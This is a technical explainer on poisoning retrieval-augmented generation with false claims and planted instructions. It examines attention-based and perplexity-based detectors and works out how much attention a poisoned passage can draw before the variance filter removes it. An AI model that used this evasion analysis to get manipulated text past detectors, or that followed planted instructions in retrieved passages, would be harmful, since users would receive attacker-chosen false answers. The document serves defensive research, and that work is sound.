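# Adaptive attacks that hide attention and next-token probability signals from detectors

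## Retrieved text, poisoned text and the signals a model produces as it answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a query using passages fetched from a database or the web. Google Search uses RAG to write the overviews in its results, and companies use it to build assistants that draw on their own documents. The passages supply facts that the model's training data lacked. However, anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page or publish a website may be able to get text into the model's input. A poisoned passage is text that an attacker has placed in the source material to make the model give a particular wrong answer, called the target answer.

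Some defences look for poisoned passages by examining internal signals, which are quantities a language model computes as it writes. Attention weights, for example, record how heavily each part of the response draws on each part of the input, and next-token probabilities record the probability the model assigns to each possible continuation. If one passage out of ten has made the response differ from what the other nine support, these signals may show it. But an attacker who knows about the detector can mount an adaptive attack, rewriting the passage until the signals look ordinary. It is an open question how far the passage can be rewritten before it no longer affects the response as intended.

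### One query through the pipeline

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, built a detector that uses attention weights in RAG systems and then attacked it. One of their test queries asks how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Familia, Barcelona's unfinished church, are complete. The correct answer is 5, and the attacker's target answer is 3.

A component called the retriever first selects the passages, ten of them in these experiments. When searching a fixed database, a retriever typically turns the query and every passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. On the web, a search engine's ranking determines which passages are selected. For the Sagrada Familia query, Google Search supplied snippets averaging about 190 characters. One of the ten passages was poisoned, so the corruption fraction ε,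 the share of retrieved passages that the attacker controls, was 0.1. Choudhary and colleagues inserted the poisoned passage by hand, as earlier studies had done. Their results therefore show the effect of a poisoned passage once it is in the retrieved set, but not how often one would be retrieved.

The system then joins an instruction, the ten passages and the query into one sequence. The model splits this sequence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its response one token at a time, adding each new token to the sequence before it computes the next. This standard arrangement does not mark any passage as less trustworthy than another.

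Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answered 3. The wording of the passages partly explains this answer. The benign passage that drew the most attention quotes an official saying that work on five of the six towers has started, which only loosely supports 5. The poisoned passage states in the question's own terms that 3 of the 6 are complete, and does so twice because the researchers repeated the text to simulate a strong attacker.

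### False claims and planted instructions

The poisoned passage about the towers is simply a false statement about a building. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack that produces such passages in *PoisonedRAG*. They reasoned that the retriever must select the passage for the query and the model must give the target answer when it reads it, so they build the passage from two parts. The first part resembles the query closely enough for the retriever to select the passage, and in the simplest version it is the query itself. The second is a short false account that the attacker has a language model write. The attacker checks that a model gives the target answer when it sees only this account, and on average it takes fewer than three attempts to get one that works.

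A prompt injection instead places instructions in data that the model reads, so that the model follows them rather than doing the user's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can do this remotely, by planting the instructions where a retriever is likely to find them. The attack works because a RAG system gives the model data and instructions in the same stream of text. In the version that Choudhary and colleagues test, the passage tells the model to return the target answer to the query, without making any factual claims.

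A false claim reads like any other claim in a search snippet, where an instruction looks out of place, and Zou and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method. Which type changes more answers depends on the model. Llama 2 was tested without a defence on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, with one poisoned passage in ten. It gave the target answer to 88.2% of queries when the passage contained an instruction and to 17.2% when it contained a false claim. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, GPT-4o was slightly more vulnerable to false claims (25.0%) than to instructions (19.6%).

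### Attention weights and next-token probabilities

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. When the model computes its next token, every head scores each token already in the sequence for relevance and converts the scores into weights. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score that links position *i* to token *j*, the weight is

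*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can see. Arranged as a grid, with a row for each step of generation and a column for each visible token, the weights in every row sum to one. Attention is thus a fixed budget: a passage that receives more of it leaves less for everything else.

Suppose that the model is about to write the number of towers, and consider just two heads. The figures here are invented.

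| | Poisoned passage | Nine benign passages together | Instruction, query and response so far | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

On average, the poisoned passage receives 0.25 and each benign passage 0.04. Head B alone would not have raised suspicion. Choudhary and colleagues average over all layers and heads so that their measure, the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS), does not depend on any one head. They treat attention as an approximate signal of dependence, which seems appropriately cautious, since a large weight does not prove that a passage caused the answer.

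After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these also sum to one. With ten benign passages, it might give 0.70 to "5" and 0.08 to "3". With a poisoned passage among them, it might give 0.30 to "5" and 0.55 to "3". A reader of the response sees only the "3", but the probabilities show that "5" was still fairly likely. The probability of a longer response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.90, 0.55 and 0.95 give 0.47.

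The operator of an open model such as Llama 2 can read its attention weights and next-token probabilities directly. A business that rents access to GPT-4o cannot see its attention weights and depends on the provider for any probabilities. Choudhary and colleagues worked around this by feeding the same passages to Mistral-7B, a small open model, and using its attention weights instead. This measures which text influences Mistral, so it helps only to the extent that the same text influences GPT-4o. The overlap was evidently considerable, because false claims led GPT-4o to the target answer on 26.6% of RealtimeQA queries before passages were filtered using Mistral's weights and on 9.2% afterward.

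### What the attacker knows and controls

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of defences against prompt injection and related attacks, distinguish three test settings. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter any signal. A more limited attacker receives the model's output probabilities, and the most limited sees only the text it writes. In a RAG system the attacker may also know, or not know, the retriever, the benign passages and the defence. The assumptions vary widely between studies:

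| Attack | Retriever | Benign passages | Model internals | Defence | Poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not considered | 5 injected, 5 retrieved |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Not considered | 5 injected, 5 retrieved |
| Adaptive attack of Choudhary and colleagues | Known | Known | Known | Known | 1 among the retrieved passages |

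All of these attackers know the query in advance, and the adaptive attacker is unusually well informed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared thirteen attacks. None assumes access to the model's parameters, and only one assumes knowledge of the database's contents. It is still useful to test against a well-informed attacker, because a defence that withstands one who is fully informed will also withstand the others. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. However, a defence that fails this test may still stop most real attackers, who may be unable to get the exact benign passages that such an attack needs.

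The number of poisoned passages matters at least as much as knowledge. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, Zou and colleagues report that their black-box attack made Llama 2 give the target answer to 97% of queries. They injected five passages per query into a system that retrieves five, so almost everything the model read was poisoned. Choudhary and colleagues used the same dataset, Wikipedia database and retriever but only one poisoned passage, and the rate for Llama 2 was 48.0%. It fell to 5.8% when the benign passages came from Google Search. Llama 2 also answered more questions correctly with Google's results when there was no attack (59% against 46%), so the rate most likely fell because those results stated the right answer more often and outweighed the false one.

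Other work partly supports this. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that PoisonedRAG is effective only when poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved texts. That could be consistent with the 48.0% if many of the Wikipedia passages were relevant to the query but didn't answer it. Zhang and colleagues added correct-answer texts to the Natural Questions database in two steps, and the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. But part of that decline occurred simply because the added texts displaced poisoned ones from the retrieved set.

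### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text, or the same method of producing it, whatever defence is in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, by an adversary who uses that knowledge.

The distinction matters because a detector can score well on fixed attacks for two reasons. It may look for a mark that every successful attack must leave, or for one that these attacks leave only because their designers had no reason to avoid it. Tests on fixed attacks cannot distinguish the two cases, so operators cannot use them to predict what will happen when someone studies the detector and responds.

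In an early example from image classification, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. One method used a separate neural network, which recognised altered images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy when the attacker had not tried to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into one function and searched for images that fooled both. They succeeded every time, and the alterations needed to be only about 10% larger.

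Language-model defences have fared similarly. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One of the twelve repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on its task. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search tailored to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. These results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand adaptive ones. They do not show that an attention-based detector would fail, because none of the twelve defences reads attention weights.

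It is also not enough for a defence's designers to run their own adaptive attack, which may fail because it is poorly built rather than because the defence is strong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen image-classifier defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

### Measuring success and detection

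The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacked queries on which the response contains the target answer. Robust accuracy is the percentage of attacked queries that the system still answers correctly. Choudhary and colleagues count a response as correct only if it contains the right answer and omits the target, so a response that mentions both 3 and 5 towers counts as a success for the attacker. Text matching is crude but serviceable. When Zou and colleagues checked responses by hand, their results differed from the automatic ones by at most eight percentage points.

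The ASR and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. When Choudhary and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a later model from Meta, on RealtimeQA with no defence against false claims, the ASR was 29.4% and robust accuracy was 21.0%. The other 49.6% of responses gave neither the target answer nor the correct one. Accuracy without an attack was 71.0%, so the attack lowered it by 50 points, and responses that gave the target answer can account for at most 29.4 of those points. On at least a fifth of the queries, the attack therefore prevented a correct answer without producing the target, and the ASR does not include these failures.

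A detector's false negative rate is the share of manipulated inputs it passes as clean, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. When few inputs are manipulated, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 retrieved sets of passages contain a poisoned passage, and a detector has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 90 poisoned sets and 495 clean ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false.

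A poisoned passage can evade a detector without changing the model's answer. Suppose there are 100 attacked queries, each with one poisoned passage. The detector passes 60 of the passages, and 25 responses contain the target answer, so the false negative rate is 60% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. If the attacker then tones the passages down, the detector might pass 95 of them while only 8 responses contain the target answer. The false negative rate would rise to 95%, but the ASR would fall to 8%, about a third of its earlier value.

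Choudhary and colleagues found roughly this when they considered the simplest way to hide from an attention-based detector. Much of the attention on a poisoned passage falls on the words that match the target answer, such as the "3" in the claim about the towers. Deleting those words makes the passage look more ordinary, but it also removes most of what led the model to answer 3. An adaptive attacker therefore has to search for other wording that keeps the attention low and the answer wrong.

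## Detecting a poisoned passage by its share of attention

An attacker who wants a passage to draw less attention needs to know how the detector measures attention and what level triggers it. Choudhary and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) use NPAS, the percentage of the response's attention to all retrieved passages that goes to one passage. Their Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) removes the highest-scoring passages as long as the variance of these percentages exceeds a threshold. The score and the filtering rule can both be worked through by hand to estimate roughly how much attention a poisoned passage can draw before the filter removes it.

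### From attention weights to NPAS

If the response has *l* tokens and the input has *T*, each head's attention weights form an *l* × *T* grid. Averaging these grids over all layers and heads gives a grid *A*, where *A*[*i*, *j*] is the mean attention from response token *i* to input token *j*.

The next step is to give each passage a score. For passage *z*, find the α tokens that receive the most attention and add up what they receive from the whole response:

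Score(*z*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*[*i*, *j*],

where *i* runs over the response tokens and *j* over the α most attended tokens of the passage. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and α = ∞, which counts every token in the passage.

Finally, divide each passage's score by the total for all the retrieved passages:

NPAS(*z*) = 100 × Score(*z*) / (sum of the scores of all retrieved passages).

The percentages always add up to 100, so with ten passages they average 10. In the invented example with two heads, the poisoned passage received 0.25 of the attention and the nine benign passages together received 0.36. With α = ∞ and a response of one token, the poisoned passage's NPAS is 0.25/0.61, or 41%, and each benign passage has 6.6%. The calculation excludes the 0.39 that went to the instruction, the query and the response so far. Longer responses produce larger raw scores, and models differ in how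 much attention they give the instruction, so without the division, a threshold that suited one query or model would be wrong for another.

### Why a few words carry most of the score

When Llama 2 wrongly answered that 3 towers of the Sagrada Familia were complete, tokens such as "3", "of" and "6" in the poisoned passage each received more attention than many entire benign passages. Choudhary and colleagues call such tokens heavy hitters, a term from research on reducing language models' memory use. As the model writes the attacker's target answer, its attention concentrates on the input words that support that answer. Benign passages seldom contain the wrong answer, so nearly all of those words are in the poisoned passage. The words that support a correct answer usually appear in several passages, so the attention is spread among them.

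The pattern holds beyond this query. Choudhary and colleagues studied attacks that succeeded against an undefended system, across two models and three datasets. The most attended token in the poisoned passage received between 2.6 and 6 times as much attention as the most attended token in a benign passage.

If a few tokens carry the signal, counting all the others mostly adds noise, and the noise grows with the length of the passage. For example, a benign passage of 40 tokens might have five that receive 0.002 each and 35 that receive 0.0002 each (again, invented figures). Its score is 0.017 at α = ∞ and 0.010 at α = 5. Adding 40 more tokens of background text at 0.0002 each raises the score at α = ∞ by almost half, to 0.025, although the passage has no more influence on the answer than before. The score at α = 5 stays at 0.010.

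In the experiments with Google Search, benign passages averaged about 190 characters, planted instructions between 150 and 197, and the false claims from PoisonedRAG between 369 and 391. A small α keeps the longer passages from scoring high on length alone and prevents an attacker from padding the benign text around a passage to dilute its share. A longer passage still offers more tokens from which to draw the top five, so Choudhary and colleagues' description of the score as invariant to length for any fixed α is slightly too strong.

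Ideally α would equal the number of heavy hitters, which tends to grow with the length of the target answer. But the operator doesn't know the target answer, so they have to guess α. No single value was best across the tests, and in some of them the choice made a large difference.

### How the filter removes passages

The AV Filter needs two settings. One is the variance threshold, δ. The other is ε, the largest corruption fraction that the operator expects, which fixes how many passages the filter may remove. With ten passages and ε = 0.1, it can remove only one. The procedure is as follows:

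1. Compute NPAS for every passage and reorder the passages by score. Models tend to pay slightly more attention to text near the end of the input, and reordering reduces the effect of a passage's original position.
2. Compute NPAS again for the reordered passages, and take the variance of the scores.
3. If the variance is at or below δ, stop.
4. Otherwise remove the passage with the highest score. If the removal budget allows another removal, return to step 2.

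The model then answers from the passages that remain. Since NPAS depends on a response, the model must write one before the filter can score the passages. At ε = 0.1, the model writes up to three responses per query: one for sorting, one for scoring and, if the filter has removed a passage, one for the final answer.

Recomputing the scores matters when there is more than one poisoned passage. If two poisoned passages each receive 25% of the attention and eight benign ones each receive 6.25%, the variance is 56.3, so the filter removes one of the poisoned passages. If the model divides its attention among the remaining nine in the same proportions, the other poisoned passage receives 33.3% and the variance rises to 61.7. With a large enough budget, the filter removes that passage too.

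To set the threshold, Choudhary and colleagues ran Llama 2 on clean RealtimeQA passages with α = ∞ and computed the variance for each query. They took the mean plus one standard deviation, 26.2, and used this value for every other model, dataset and α. A threshold this close to the mean is bound to flag many clean sets, about 16% if the variances follow a bell curve. Choudhary and colleagues accepted this because losing one benign passage usually does less harm than keeping a poisoned one. The exact value doesn't seem critical, since the ASR and robust accuracy on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA changed little for thresholds between 10 and 40.

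### How much attention can pass

The threshold implies a limit on the attention that a poisoned passage can receive. Suppose that one passage out of ten has a share of *p* percent and the other nine divide the rest equally. The mean is 10. The poisoned passage is *p* − 10 above it, and each benign passage is (*p* − 10)/9 below it. Averaging the squared differences gives

variance = [(*p* − 10)² + 9 × ((*p* − 10)/9)²] / 10 = (*p* − 10)²/9.

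| Share of the poisoned passage | Share of each benign passage | Variance | Result at δ = 26.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.9% | 11.1 | Passes |
| 25% | 8.3% | 25.0 | Passes |
| 30% | 7.8% | 44.4 | Removed |
| 41% | 6.6% | 106.8 | Removed |

The limit on a passage's share of attention is about 25.4%. At that level, the poisoned passage still draws three times as much attention as any benign one, so an attacker does not have to lower its share to the average.

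However, benign passages never receive exactly equal shares, since one may answer the question directly while another only mentions the topic. If *v* is the variance of the nine benign shares around their own mean, the total becomes (*p* − 10)²/9 + 0.9*v*. If their standard deviation is 4 percentage points, *v* is 16 and their variation adds 14.4 to the total. This leaves 11.8 for the poisoned passage and lowers its limit to about 20%. If the benign shares are uneven enough, the filter will remove a passage even when none is poisoned.

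The limit rises when the attacker controls more passages. If *m* of the ten have equal, elevated shares and the benign passages are equal among themselves, the variance is *m*/(10 − *m*) times the square of the difference between each poisoned passage's share and 10%. Two poisoned passages can then receive about 40% of the attention together and still pass, and four can receive about 65%. Each one stands out less than a single poisoned passage would, and variance is a poor measure of their combined influence.

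These calculations are illustrative, since real attention shifts when passages are reordered or reworded, and an attacker cannot simply choose a passage's share of attention. But they show why Choudhary and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who control a minority of the passages. In their tests, the ASR for false claims on multiple-choice RealtimeQA reached 32.7% at ε = 0.4 even with the filter in place.

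### Results on fixed attacks

Choudhary and colleagues tested five models on 100 queries from each dataset, with one poisoned passage in ten. They placed the passage at a random position and averaged the results over five runs. None of the attacks in these tests tried to evade the filter. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and all except GPT-4o are small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The results for RealtimeQA with passages from Google Search, at α = ∞, were as follows:

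| Model | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, AV Filter | Robust accuracy, no defence | Robust accuracy, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Instruction | 88.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama 2 | False claim | 17.2% | 6.6% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction | 26.6% | 2.4% | 52.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | False claim | 23.4% | 8.6% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Instruction | 14.0% | 2.8% | 48.4% | 68.2% |
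| Llama 3.1 | False claim | 29.4% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Instruction | 49.6% | 10.3% | 24.3% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | False claim | 17.0% | 8.6% | 46.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 33.4% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | False claim | 26.6% | 9.2% | 55.6% | 61.4% |

On average, the filter cut the ASR from 32.5% to 6.7% and raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 59.0%. The same models averaged 66.0% accuracy without an attack or a defence, so the filter recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The gain was largest where the attack had been most effective. For Llama 2 and false claims, the attack had hardly reduced accuracy, and the filter lowered it slightly.

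To check that the filter was removing the right passage, Choudhary and colleagues counted how often it removed the poisoned text in attacks that had succeeded against the undefended system. This detection accuracy averaged 0.86 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 across three datasets and the three values of α. It was higher for instructions (0.94) than for false claims (0.78), and for false claims on Natural Questions it never exceeded 0.71. A false claim resembles the benign passages in topic and wording, so attention may be spread more evenly among them. The count included only successful attacks, so it does not measure how often the filter would remove a poisoned passage that had too little influence to change the answer.

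The filter also removes benign passages. Its false positive rate on clean sets, where any removal counts as a false positive, averaged 0.24. It was 0.09 for Llama 2 on multiple-choice RealtimeQA and 0.36 on Natural Questions. Choudhary and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary RealtimeQA, where the rate for Llama 2 was 0.24, somewhat above the 0.16 expected from a normal distribution.

A false alarm removes one passage out of ten, and the other nine usually still contain the answer. This is why clean accuracy, the percentage of queries answered correctly when there is no attack, fell by an average of only 4 to 6% in Choudhary and colleagues' experiments. The loss can be larger when few passages support the correct answer. If only one does, it may draw the most attention because it is useful, and the filter then removes it. The defence therefore relies on at least two benign passages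 supporting the answer.

The average also obscures a trade-off on Wikipedia passages. At α = 5, clean accuracy for Llama 2 and Mistral-7B fell by 9 to 16 percentage points. At α = ∞ it did not change, which suggests that the filter seldom removed anything from clean Wikipedia sets, but the filter also stopped fewer attacks at this setting. Without a defence, planted instructions made Llama 2 give the target answer to 90.2% of queries on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The filter reduced this to 11.4% at α = 5 but only to 44.0% at α = ∞. On Natural Questions with Wikipedia passages, the ASR fell from 85.6% to 6.4% at α = 5 but only to 45.6% at α = ∞.

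Length may explain the gap. An instruction is a single short sentence, so when every token is counted, its few heavily attended words are weighed against all the background text in the encyclopedia passages. The threshold may also contribute, since Choudhary and colleagues set it using search snippets with α = ∞ and never adjusted it for Wikipedia or smaller values of α.

The filter also worked poorly on a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On Natural Questions with Google's results, it reduced the ASR for instructions from 33.0% to only 19.3% at α = ∞ and 29.3% at α = 5. For false claims on RealtimeQA at α = 5, the ASR rose from 17.0% to 20.3%. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so most of its response consists of tokens other than the answer. This could weaken the link between attention and the target answer, although Choudhary and colleagues did not test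 that explanation.

They also tried three other attacks based on false content. For Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, the filter at α = ∞ cut the ASR of one from 39.8% to 1.8% and of another from 22.0% to 2.4%. It was less effective against CorruptRAG, the attack introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cutting its ASR only from 63.4% to 38.8%, while α = 5 cut it to 15.4%. An operator who chose α = ∞ based on its results against the other two attacks would have been poorly protected against CorruptRAG.

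Some of these fixed attacks are easy to stop without internal signals. Choudhary and colleagues tried deleting the passage that ColBERTv2 ranked first. ColBERTv2 is a reranker, a separate model that orders passages by their relevance to the query. Against planted instructions, this gave a lower ASR than the AV Filter at α = ∞ in eight of nine settings, because these instructions repeat the query word for word and so look extremely relevant. Against the false claims from PoisonedRAG, the AV Filter did better in six of nine settings. The filter therefore has a clearer advantage against false claims, even though it detects them less reliably than instructions.

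An outside test produced less favourable results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, ran several fixed attacks against the filter with two poisoned passages in ten, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the answers:

| Dataset | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Instruction | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 32.3% | 16.7% |
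| HotpotQA | Instruction | 80.0% | 13.6% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| MS-MARCO | Instruction | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 51.3% | 36.7% |

MS-MARCO is a dataset of real web search queries. On all three datasets, at least half of PoisonedRAG's successes survived the filter. A third attack, HijackRAG, which inserts text designed to override the model's task, did worse, with its ASR falling from 41.0–49.2% to 11.3–15.8%. The test used two poisoned passages, which could explain part of the difference from the original results, since two passages making the same claim divide the attention between them. But the test also used a different model, so it doesn't establish the cause.

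### Answering from each passage separately

The main alternative in these tests was Certified Robust RAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It limits how much any one passage can influence the answer, rather than trying to find the poisoned passage. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately and then combines the answers. Xiang and colleagues chose this design so that they could prove bounds on its worst-case performance. The system has a keyword form and a decoding form, the latter of which combines next-token probabilities.

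In the keyword form that Choudhary and colleagues tested, the model writes a separate response for each of the ten passages. The system extracts keywords from the responses and keeps those that appear in more responses than the maximum number of poisoned passages it allows for. The model then writes its final answer from these keywords. Suppose four passages about the Sagrada Familia lead to the answer 5, one leads to 3 and the others lead to "I don't know". If the system allows for one poisoned passage, it keeps "5" and drops "3". It doesn't matter how much attention the poisoned passage would have drawn among the others, because the model never reads them together.

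Averaging the published results for five models, three datasets and two attacks, all with passages from Google Search, gives the following comparison:

| Defence | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 42.4% |
| AV Filter, α = ∞ | 7.0% | 54.7% |
| Keyword form of Certified Robust RAG | 4.0% | 53.5% |

Choudhary and colleagues report that the keyword form had the lower ASR in 23 of the 30 settings and the lower robust accuracy in 17. They give the AV Filter's average ASR as 5.84%. No single value of α produces an average that low, so they probably used the best α for each setting, which an operator could not do in advance. On average, the two defences seem about equally accurate under attack, and the keyword form seems to block somewhat more target answers.

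The differences are larger for individual models. On multiple-choice RealtimeQA without an attack, Llama 2 answered 79% of queries correctly with no defence, 75% with the AV Filter at α = ∞ and 56% with the keyword form. But Llama 3.1 answered 44% correctly both with no defence and with the filter, and 61% with the keyword form. The keyword form also takes more computation because the model must write a response for every passage and then a final one.

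The system's main weakness is on questions that need several passages. For example, one passage may name a film's director and another may give the director's birthplace. Neither alone is enough to say where the film's director was born, so the model may answer "I don't know" for both. A poisoned passage that states a false birthplace for the film's director answers the question by itself, so it supplies the only keyword. That keyword appears just once and fails the count, but when no keyword passes, the system uses all of them, and the false birthplace goes into the final answer.

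The results on HotpotQA partly bear this out:

| Model | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, AV Filter, α = 5 | ASR, AV Filter, α = ∞ | ASR, keyword form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Instruction | 69.0% | 8.0% | 13.4% | 21.0% |
| Mistral-7B | False claim | 75.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 | Instruction | 90.2% | 11.4% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 | False claim | 65.6% | 17.0% | 28.6% | 20.0% |
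| GPT-4o | Instruction | 78.8% | 9.8% | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | False claim | 58.4% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 15.8% |

The AV Filter had a lower ASR than the keyword form in all six settings at α = 5, but in only three at α = ∞. Choudhary and colleagues must be exaggerating when they state that the separate responses on HotpotQA are always "I don't know". If that were true, the poisoned passage would supply the only keywords on every query, and the keyword form's ASR should be far higher than 16 to 25%. The keyword form's accuracy did not collapse either. On clean HotpotQA sets, it answered 59% of queries correctly with Mistral-7B and 43% with Llama 2, compared with 51% and 36% for the undefended system. One possible reason is that when no response contains a keyword, the system discards the passages and the model answers from memory.

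Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a similar weakness with their own adaptation of the keyword form, which differs from the original in some details. They gave Llama 3 five passages per query, one of them poisoned, and compared its answers to the same 100 queries with and without the defence. On HotpotQA, the defence prevented the target answer on 15 queries but introduced it on 15 others, so the ASR stayed at 60%. On Natural Questions, where one passage is more often enough to answer the question, the ASR fell from 64% to 42%. The count includes responses that mention the target only to reject it, so some of the 15 introduced cases may be harmless.

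The AV Filter can be combined with the keyword form because the filter changes only which passages the model reads. Choudhary and colleagues first removed suspicious passages with the filter at α = ∞, then applied the keyword form to the rest. Across three models, three datasets and two attacks, the ASR averaged 1.22% and never exceeded 3%. To succeed against this combination, an attack has to get a passage past the filter and influence the answer built from the separate responses.

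The combination does less well on accuracy. Against instructions on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B answered 79% of queries correctly with the filter alone, 58% with both defences, and 57% with the keyword form alone. The size of the improvement for GPT-4o is also uncertain, because its ASR with the keyword form against instructions on RealtimeQA is 15% in this comparison and 4.0% in the main one. The 1.22% comes entirely from fixed attacks.

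## Detecting manipulation from next-token probabilities

The AV Filter uses only attention, not the next-token probabilities that the model assigns to the text it reads and writes. An operator can use these probabilities to score each retrieved passage before the model answers, in the hope that manipulated text is harder to predict than ordinary writing. An operator can also limit how far any one passage can shift the probabilities from which the model generates its answer.

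### Scoring a passage by its perplexity

The usual score for a passage is its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the passage's tokens. For a passage of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Here are three sequences of four tokens, with invented probabilities:

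| Sequence | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.8 |
| One unexpected token | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.0001 | 20 |
| Four unexpected tokens | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 1,000 |

In a longer passage, ordinary text can mask a short stretch of gibberish. If 80 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another 20 have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole passage has a perplexity of only 44. That is below the 95th percentile of 48.6 that Qian (2026) reported in *SilentRetrieval* for benign passages from Natural Questions, measured with GPT-2. The mean for those passages was 28.4.

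One remedy is to score the text in short windows and flag it if any window exceeds the threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both the whole-text filter and a version with ten-token windows against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

### Gibberish and fluent falsehoods

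Perplexity filters work best against text that an attacker produces by token-level search. In greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, the attacker starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. The attacker then tries some of them and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the desired output. This objective doesn't reward readable text, so the result is usually gibberish. When Jain and colleagues added 20-token GCG strings to harmful requests, at most 1% of the prompts passed the plain filter on any of five small models, and none passed the windowed filter.

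Token-swapping attacks on retrievers have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter can easily recognise documents produced by HotFlip, an older token-swapping method. The filter performed poorly on documents from a different attack, which searches over continuous numerical representations instead.

A false claim written by a language model is harder to detect, because the model tends to produce probable tokens. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, which is a poor guide to whether it is true, and a single false detail raises it only slightly. For example, if a 40-token passage about the Sagrada Familia says "3" towers where the truth is "5", and the scoring model finds "3" a third as probable as "5", the passage's perplexity rises by only about 3%.

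*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports how well perplexity, computed with Llama 2, separates clean documents from those produced by an attack called DEJA. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.548 on Natural Questions, 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.197 on FiQA, a collection of financial texts. On FiQA, the DEJA documents had a mean perplexity of 11.4, against 20.1 for the clean ones, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would mostly have removed genuine financial writing.

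### The perplexity filter against poisoned passages

Choudhary and colleagues compared the AV Filter with a simple perplexity filter, among other defences. The model that writes the answer computes the perplexity of each of the ten passages (Mistral-7B does this for GPT-4o), and the filter removes the passage with the highest perplexity, whatever its value. With Mistral-7B on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, false claims from PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 30.0% with no defence, 31.6% with the perplexity filter and 8.4% with the AV Filter at α = ∞.

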